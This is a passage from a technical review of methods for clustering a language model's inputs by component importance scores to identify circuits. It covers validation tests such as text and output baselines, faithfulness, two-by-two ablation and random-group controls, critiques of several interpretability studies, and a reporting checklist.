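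Splitting this cluster would probably produce subclusters such as "3 to 4" and "7 to 8", rather than one for succession and one for copying, because general succession contributes to many of the predictions while the copying features differ from digit to digit. These subclusters could pass every test above, including ablation, since removing the feature for "3" should mainly damage lists that have reached 3. But they would be many instances of one kind of mechanism. Separating succession from copying requires grouping the components or describing each input as a mixture.

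### Name order and language

Franco and colleagues found groups within groups in a multilingual IOI experiment. They wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders, and clustered the circuits in two models. In mGPT, a model trained on many languages, the circuits grouped first by name order and then, within each order, by language. In Gemma-2 2B, they grouped only by language, which fits the weak effect of name order on its English circuits.

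Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages, so the difference lay mainly in the signals between them. To see whether the language groups were meaningful, Franco and colleagues compared the average distance between matching prompts in two languages with how different the languages are, according to a database called URIEL+. The correlations were:

| Linguistic distance | mGPT | Gemma-2 2B |
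|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Family tree ("genetic") | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Four languages make only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive. A correlation across six independent pairs would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level by the usual test, and these pairs are not independent because each language appears in three of them. English is also the only one of the four that is not a Romance language, so any measure that separates it from the other three will tend to correlate with linguistic distance, even one that responds only to shared vocabulary.

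The mGPT result also shows a limit of nested splitting. Name order and language vary independently in these prompts, but a tree has to split by one first and then repeat the other split in every branch, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 subclusters. If the model handles each language the same way for both name orders, there are only 2 + 4 = 6 variations to explain, and the eight subclusters are combinations of them.

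### Grouping examples by training direction

An alternative is to group the same examples several times, each time by a different aspect of the model. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, did this with the history of training. They wanted to separate the skills behind polygenic predictions, which a single loss curve mixes together. Their method is called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation):

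1. Choose a set of directions in the space of the model's parameters. Kangaslahti and colleagues used directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various points in training.
2. For each example and direction, estimate how much the model's movement along that direction changed the loss on that example.
3. Add up these changes over training, which gives every example one curve per direction.
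4. Cluster the curves separately for each direction.

For an example *x* and a direction *b*, the estimated change between two saved versions of the model is

(*b* · ∇*L*(*x*)) × (*b* · Δθ) + a correction for curvature

where Δθ is the change in the parameters. If the gradient along *b* is −0.4 and the parameters move by 0.05 along *b*, the loss falls by about 0.02. An example can belong to one cluster along one direction and to a different one along another.

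Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer model that they trained to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires two skills, which are adding the digits in the right column and, in some cases, carrying a 1 from the column before. In 457 + 168, for instance, the tens digit is 5 + 6 plus the 1 carried from 7 + 8. Clustering whole loss curves largely grouped the answers' digits by column, because the model learned the columns at different times. It did not find carrying:

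| Basis for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Share of all carries in that cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss curves | 51% | 77% |
| Loss changes for 50 individual parameters | 79% | 77% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 66% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 74% |

Column and carrying are two ways to group the same data, like name order and language, and POLCA recovered both without nesting one inside the other. The results with random directions suggest that much of the improvement comes from looking at directions separately, and less from which directions are chosen. But random directions did much worse at finding skills that the model learned late, after the overall loss had levelled off. Only 3% of their clusters showed such a late change, compared with 36% for the high-curvature directions.

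The comparison somewhat favours POLCA. Clustering whole loss curves gives one set of clusters, while POLCA uses up to 50 directions to give many sets, and the table shows the purest cluster from all of them. Finding that cluster also required labels showing which digits involved a carry. In ordinary text, a researcher would have to decide which directions to trust without such labels.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and applied POLCA to it. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One such cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. They chose the final descriptions by hand, based on the examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

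POLCA groups examples that improved at the same time through parameter movement in the same direction, whereas clustering importance vectors groups inputs that depend on the same components in the finished model. A direction can involve parameters in every head and MLP block, so a POLCA cluster does not identify a circuit. Two mechanisms in different heads could also develop along one direction and appear as a single skill. POLCA also needs many checkpoints from throughout training, which are not available for most large models.

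## Testing whether a cluster reflects a mechanism

Inputs in the same cluster have similar importance vectors. A common mechanism would explain the similarity, but so might any of the following:

| Rival explanation | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same next token | All the inputs continue with "to", and the last layers dominate the scores | Cluster by output alone |
| Similar wording or position | All the inputs are software licences, cut off at the same point | Cluster by text alone, or reword the inputs |
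| Shared upstream cause | An early component detects French, and later heads respond without affecting the prediction | Ablate the later heads |
| Effects that cancel | One head adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2 | Ablate both heads together |
| Noise in the score | Gradient estimates are too low on some of the inputs | Resample, try a second score, run exact ablations |

A shared upstream cause is mainly a risk when researchers cluster activations or attention patterns. A component with no effect should have an importance score near zero, but a poor estimate of that score may be further from zero.

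### Clustering by text and by output

To check the first two explanations, a researcher can cluster the same inputs twice more without using the model's internals. One clustering uses only the text, such as the last ten tokens. The other uses only the output, such as the next token. Both should have as many clusters as the original, with similar sizes, because the number and sizes of clusters affect how well two clusterings can agree.

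The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures the agreement by looking at pairs of inputs:

ARI = (*n* − *e*) / (*a* − *e*)

Here *n* is the number of pairs that both clusterings put together, *e* is the number expected by chance, and *a* is the number of pairs that each clustering puts together, averaged over the two. The ARI is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When both clusterings split a large sample into two equal groups, the ARI is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of inputs on which they agree, so 75% agreement gives an ARI of only 0.25.

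If the importance clusters have a high adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the text clusters, clustering by importance scores has revealed nothing that a text search would have missed, so any evidence for a mechanism has to come from ablation. The clusters could still reflect a mechanism, since a model may well process licences in one way and recipes in another. The most informative inputs are those on which the two clusterings disagree, such as two prompts with the same wording in different importance clusters.

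Cho and colleagues made this kind of comparison for a model's answers to ambiguous questions. Clusters based on meaning were compact when measured by meaning but loose when measured by feature contributions, and the reverse was true of clusters based on contributions. They matched the clusterings by the entropy of their cluster sizes, so the number of clusters is unlikely to explain the difference.

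A stricter way to rule out the next token as the explanation is to cluster only inputs that continue with the same token. If every input is followed by "to", the next token cannot explain why the inputs form separate groups. Another useful baseline is a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has not learned any mechanisms, so clusters that also appear in it must come from the text or the method.

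### Checking the scores on new inputs

Clusters that disappear in a random half of the sample, or with another importance score, may be noise. But two reasonable scores can differ a lot. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves total importance as it passes back through the layers. On the same inputs, the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

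If a cluster appears with one score and not the other, the next step is to check whether each score finds circuits that work at all. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections and tested each circuit on new prompts of the kind they had used to find it. All 69 circuits from EAP-IG had a faithfulness above 0.3, with a median of 0.90. Of the 59 circuits from the simpler EAP, 17 scored below 0.3, including four at zero or less. Where EAP fails this badly, we can learn little about the clusters from its disagreement with EAP-IG.

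Testing a cluster with the scores that produced it is circular. Suppose a head has no effect on any input, and its estimated scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. Splitting the inputs at the mean score gives two groups that average about +0.4 and −0.4, a difference of 0.8 nats, although exact ablation would show no difference.

Exact ablation on the original inputs fixes this error, but the researcher also needs new inputs, because the selected components may have happened to matter only on the original ones. It isn't obvious how to assign new inputs to clusters, and Rai and colleagues leave this open. Assigning each input to the nearest cluster centre uses the importance score again. A more independent method is to write a description of the cluster, such as "numbered lists that have reached 3", and collect new texts that fit it. This also tests whether the researcher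 has understood what the inputs have in common.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's behaviour on its own. Rai and colleagues use the formula

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is an output measure such as the logit difference, *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated.

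A circuit is complete if it contains everything that contributes to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues measure this by ablating the circuit and computing the faithfulness of the rest of the model, which should be close to 0. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. In the earlier example, a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 2.5 only if the name mover is missing. A circuit with just the name mover has a faithfulness of 3/3 = 1, but the rest of the model has a faithfulness of 2.5/3 = 0.83, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding the backup head to the circuit lowers the faithfulness of the rest of the model to 0.

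The original IOI study by Wang and colleagues used a stricter definition of completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit, removing *K* from both the circuit and the full model should leave them performing about equally well. In the example, removing the name mover leaves the circuit's performance at 0 and the full model's at 2.5. Testing every subset is impractical, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

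Faithfulness is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the full model hardly outperforms the fully ablated one. In Rai and colleagues' experiments, 125 of 817 faithfulness values fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and the highest was 2.49, so researchers should also report the values of *m*. Faithfulness also depends on the replacement value. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports several checks instead of one number, partly because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods.

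Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar ideas into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: after ablation of the circuit, the remaining model's performance on an input should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
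- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They applied these tests to four circuits from trained transformers. The induction circuit passed the second and third tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only the third. The circuits for IOI and for choosing a later year passed none. The tests are very hard to pass, and all four circuits were far from random subnetworks. A cluster's circuit can therefore be informative without passing them, but researchers should say which tests it failed.

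Even if a cluster's circuit is faithful and complete, another cluster could have the same circuit. In that case, the boundary between them wouldn't reflect a difference in mechanism.

### The two-by-two test

To test whether two clusters depend on different components, a researcher can ablate each cluster's components on both sets of inputs. Here are invented results, measured as the increase in loss in nats:

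| Ablated components | Cluster A's inputs | Cluster B's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster A's | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Cluster B's | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Random set, matched for size and layers | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Ablating A's components hurts performance on A's inputs much more than on B's, and ablating B's components does the reverse. Both comparisons are necessary because the first result alone could mean that A's inputs are more sensitive to damage of any kind. Ablating the random set shows how much damage to expect from removing that many components from those layers. A full test would use many random sets, matched separately to A's and B's components.

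The difference between the clusters can be summarised as (2.0 − 0.3) + (1.6 − 0.4) = 2.9 nats, but the four separate values are more useful, because they can fail in different ways:

| A's components on A, on B | B's components on A, on B | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.3 | 0.4, 1.6 | The clusters depend on different components |
| 2.0, 1.9 | 1.8, 2.0 | Both clusters depend on the same components |
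| 0.5, 1.5 | 0.6, 1.8 | B's inputs are sensitive to any damage |
| 2.0, 0.2 | 1.5, 1.6 | B's components include some that A's inputs need |

In the last row, B's components do nearly equal damage to both clusters, even though the summary value of 1.9 nats looks like a clear pass.

Real circuits often follow the second pattern. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and when they ablated other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with EAP-IG and 5.4 points more with relevance patching. For circuits of individual neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B gave a difference similar to that for neurons. So with large components, even tasks as different as addition and IOI may fail the two-by-two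 test.

One remedy is to ablate only the components that are in one circuit but not the other. Li and Subramani tried this with heads and MLP blocks, and it worked only for addition. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each remaining task, ablating the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

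*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found more specific effects with groups of sparse autoencoder features. Ablating the features for facts about countries mostly left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100%. But ablating the features for changing verb forms lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%.

The two-by-two test also works with faithfulness, by running each circuit alone on both sets of inputs. Rai and colleagues' results for IOI in GPT-2 small include two useful pairs. One compares prompts about named people with prompts that use single letters instead of names, and the other compares the two name orders:

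| Prompts X and Y | X's circuit on X | Y's circuit on X | Y's circuit on Y | X's circuit on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and letters | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ABBA and BABA | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

For names and letters, each circuit does clearly better on its own prompts than the other circuit does. For name order, the test succeeds in only one direction. The ABBA circuit does much worse than the BABA circuit on BABA prompts, but the BABA circuit does nearly as well as the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts. Scores from ablating each connection gave the same pattern. The ABBA circuit then scored 0.54 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.94 for the BABA circuit, while the BABA circuit scored 0.93 on ABBA prompts, slightly above the ABBA circuit's 0.87.

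This weakens Franco and colleagues' inference from their clusters that GPT-2 small has separate mechanisms for the two name orders. The BABA circuit may contain everything needed to process ABBA prompts. But it has about 1,600 connections, roughly ten times as many as Franco and colleagues' circuits, so it could contain two mechanisms.

Random splits are an important control here too. Rai and colleagues also tested the clusters' circuits on new prompts for the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. Four pairs showed a clear boundary, with different circuits covering different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker one. But random splits of the same sizes also produced a boundary in two of the seven pairs.

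### Ablating groups of attention heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, used ablation to test groups found by clustering. The study clusters attention heads, not inputs, and uses attention patterns instead of importance scores. It is still relevant, because input clusters need the same kind of test and because one experiment grouped the inputs first. The procedure has four steps:

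1. On each of 2,000 inputs, record the largest attention weight that each head gives to any position. Mark the head +1 if this weight is above the head's median over all inputs, and −1 otherwise.
2. Predict each head's marks from those of all the other heads with a logistic regression. The coefficients show how strongly two heads are coupled after accounting for the rest.
3. Apply spectral clustering to the absolute values of the couplings, and choose one group of heads.
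4. Set the outputs of those heads to zero, and compare the damage with that from five random groups of the same size.

The comparison uses a z-score, which is the chosen group's effect minus the average effect of the random groups, divided by the standard deviation of the random groups' effects. Xu tested OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, two open models with about a billion parameters each, on ordinary text and on synthetic sequences of random tokens where induction gives the answer. A third model, OLMoE, has a different design.

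| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Average for random groups | z-score for loss | Change in right token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, ordinary, inside the stratum | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −1.52 |
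| OLMoE, ordinary, outside it | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | −12.94 | +0.24 |

Xu counts the four groups in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B as passing. The 25-head group passes only weakly, because it is spread over seven layers and mixes heads with different functions. The most compact group is the five heads in OLMo 1B, which are all in the first layer. Removing them raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer, which raised it by 1.78.

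#### The OLMoE result

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. On ordinary text, clustering OLMoE's attention heads over all 2,000 inputs gave groups that barely matched existing labels for the heads' attention patterns (ARI 0.006). Xu suspected that the heads work together differently depending on which experts are active, and that pooling the inputs hid these differences.

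Xu therefore used k-means to divide the inputs into four strata by their routing weights, and clustered the heads separately within each. In one stratum, with 637 inputs, the ARI rose to 0.191. As a control, Xu randomly divided the inputs into four groups ten times and took the highest ARI each time. These values had a mean of 0.085 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so the result for the routing strata was 3.05 standard deviations above the control mean.

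When Xu removed a hidden group of 22 heads that the clustering seemed to reveal in that stratum, the loss fell by 0.65 nats inside the stratum and by 1.25 nats outside it. If the heads carried out a computation that these inputs needed, removing them should have raised the loss, especially inside the stratum. Xu concludes that only ablation can confirm a circuit proposed by clustering.

The random partitions may also have been too weak a control. The average loss before ablation was 4.20 inside the stratum and 7.65 outside it, whereas random groups would have had roughly equal losses. Sorting the inputs by loss alone might have revealed the same heads, but Xu did not test this.

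#### How strong the evidence is

Ranking the chosen group against five random groups gives limited evidence. A group no different from the random ones would still do the most damage of the six with probability 1/6, so the smallest possible p-value from ranking is 0.17. Reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random groups. A z-score can be more informative, but it requires an assumption about how the random groups' effects are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a z-score based on five groups must exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Three of the four passing groups have z-scores for the loss below this threshold.

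The exception is the z-score of 36.4, which is high in large part because the random groups differed so little from each other. Their standard deviation was 0.043 nats, compared with 0.69 for OLMo 1B on synthetic text. With a standard deviation of 0.69, the same difference in loss would give a z-score of about 2.3. Xu makes a similar point and warns against reading the result as the largest effect in the study.

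The random groups for ordinary text may also not have matched the chosen heads by layer. Xu describes matching layers only for the two synthetic tests, and the general procedure draws heads from anywhere outside the chosen group. In OLMo 1B on ordinary text, all ten chosen heads were in the first two of 16 layers, while a random ten would include about one head from those layers. Every later layer depends on the first two, so removing ten heads there could do unusual damage whether or not they form a circuit. The earlier *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses random groups with as many heads in each layer as the chosen group, because layers contribute different amounts to the output.

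The selection was not fully unsupervised either, because Xu used the earlier paper's labels for the heads' attention patterns to choose both the number of clusters and the group to test. Xu also ran the ablations on the same inputs used to form the clusters, so the study does not show that the results hold for new text.

The right token's logit, which Xu recommends as the main measure, can be misleading as well. The loss is

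loss = ln Σ e^(logit) − logit of the right token

where the sum is over all tokens. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the loss unchanged. In Pythia 1B on ordinary text, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Xu's interpretation is that later layers partly made up for the missing heads. A general fall in the logits would look the same and do no harm. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the heads matter.

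The same problem affects the OLMoE result. Inside the stratum, the right token's logit fell by 1.52. Under Xu's criteria, a fall counts as damage, but the discussion of the result describes it as the wrong direction. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, about as much as when random groups were removed. The 22 heads still fail the test, but inside the stratum only the loss suggests that removing them helped.

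The models also did badly on many of these inputs, and it is hard to identify the mechanism for a task that a model can barely do. On ordinary text, the two smaller models had an average loss of about 6 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 400 for the right token. If a model is confidently wrong, damage that spreads its probability more evenly will lower the loss. This may be why removing random heads also lowered the loss on ordinary text in all three models. On the synthetic text, OLMo 1B was right only 1% of the time, and its loss of 9.47 was worse than the 9.2 it would get by guessing evenly among the roughly 9,900 tokens used in the sequences.

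Finally, Xu used zero ablation and acknowledges that it is destructive. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) criticises another study for the same choice. Repeating the tests with mean values instead of zeros, and with matched layers, would show how much of the damage comes from the method.

Xu also tested heads earlier in training. In OLMo 1B after 2 billion tokens, the heads that would later attend mainly to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them already lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads. In Pythia 1B after 1 billion tokens, the heads that attend to the previous token already did so strongly, but removing them did no damage. An attention pattern can therefore appear before or after the heads become important, so similar patterns are weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

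### A replication with five prompts

In an undated LessWrong post, David Udell reported replicating the circuit step of Marks and colleagues' method in GPT-2 small. For each of five prompts, Udell ranked sparse autoencoder features by activation times gradient and looked at the tokens that the top-ranked feature promoted.

| Prompt | Most likely next token | Leading feature promotes |
|---|---|---|
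| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses, forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

Udell judged that only the first and fourth features correctly identified the next token. The features that fed into those two did not help, since most had no clear meaning and one, for casual exclamations, appeared in both circuits. Udell concluded that ordinary sparse autoencoders, which approximate one place in the model at a time, cannot be combined into full explanations, and that cross-layer transcoders are more promising.

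Five prompts are far too few to estimate how often the method fails. Even if they were a random sample, two successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. They were not, since most are well-known phrases that the model may have memorised. The scoring is also debatable, because a feature for surnames that follow "Michael" explains part of the prediction of "Jordan".

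The replication did not cluster inputs, so it did not test whether averaging over a cluster would give clearer circuits. Marks and colleagues kept only confident predictions, and the last two prompts would have failed even their looser cutoff. The failures do show that the method can produce an unreadable circuit for a simple prompt, even one with a very confident prediction. A circuit that is hard to read can still contain the right components, so readability and faithfulness need separate tests.

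### Models with known mechanisms

The best test of the method would use a model whose mechanisms are known, which researchers can build in several ways.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly. Shi and colleagues tested two compiled circuits, and both passed all three of their strict tests. O'Neill and Bui found the right parts of the attention heads without error in four models compiled for tasks such as sorting or reversing a list. But each compiled model does only one task, so it offers no contrasting inputs. To test input clustering, a researcher would have to compile a program that uses different procedures for different inputs.

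Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this by training transformers to follow a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds more models and tasks to InterpBench, and notes that no established method gives provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

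A third option is to train a model whose circuits are easier to isolate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They searched for the smallest circuit for each of 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Replacing each activation outside a circuit with its mean preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit severely damaged performance.

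The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. In another circuit, the model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that, because of this averaging, long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the model made them. Predicting a new error is a strong test of a proposed mechanism, and researchers could test a cluster's circuit the same way.

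A weight-sparse model would be a good place to test input clustering because it handles many tasks with small, well-understood circuits. A researcher could mix inputs from all 20 tasks, hide the labels, cluster the importance vectors and compute the ARI between the clusters and the true tasks. Tasks that share an answer but not a circuit would show whether the method groups inputs by output. A method that passed this test might still fail in ordinary models, whose circuits are larger and overlap more.

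No published study appears to have scored input clustering on a model of any of these kinds. Michaud and colleagues' artificial dataset comes closest, but its labels identify the subtasks and not the components that carry them out. Two methods for splitting a model's weights into separate mechanisms also provide useful test cases:

- *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) estimates how important each small piece of the weights is on each input, and recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models. Those estimates could serve as importance vectors for inputs whose correct clusters are known.
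- *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tests mechanisms one input at a time in a toy model with 100 input features. It ablates half of the components, once leaving out those that the current input should need and once including them. Only the second ablation should do much damage.

### A checklist for reporting a cluster

A report on a cluster should give readers the following information:

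1. The source of the inputs, the rules for excluding any, the size of the cluster, and a random selection of its members as well as the most typical ones.
2. The output measure, the replacement value and the scoring method, with a comparison between estimated scores and exact ablations on some of the inputs.
3. The clustering settings, how the researcher chose the number of clusters, the rule for stopping if there were further splits, and any use of labels.
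4. The ARI between these clusters and clusters based only on text or only on output.
5. How often the same inputs end up together in resamples and with a second importance score.
6. The faithfulness of the cluster's circuit on new inputs and that of the rest of the model, with the raw output values.
7. All four results of the two-by-two test, for the most similar cluster as well as for an unrelated one.
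8. The results for at least 19 random sets of components with the same size and layers, shown individually and not only as a z-score.
9. The effects of ablation on individual inputs, to show whether two clusters are separate or differ only in degree.
10. The number of clusters that the researcher tested, including those that failed.
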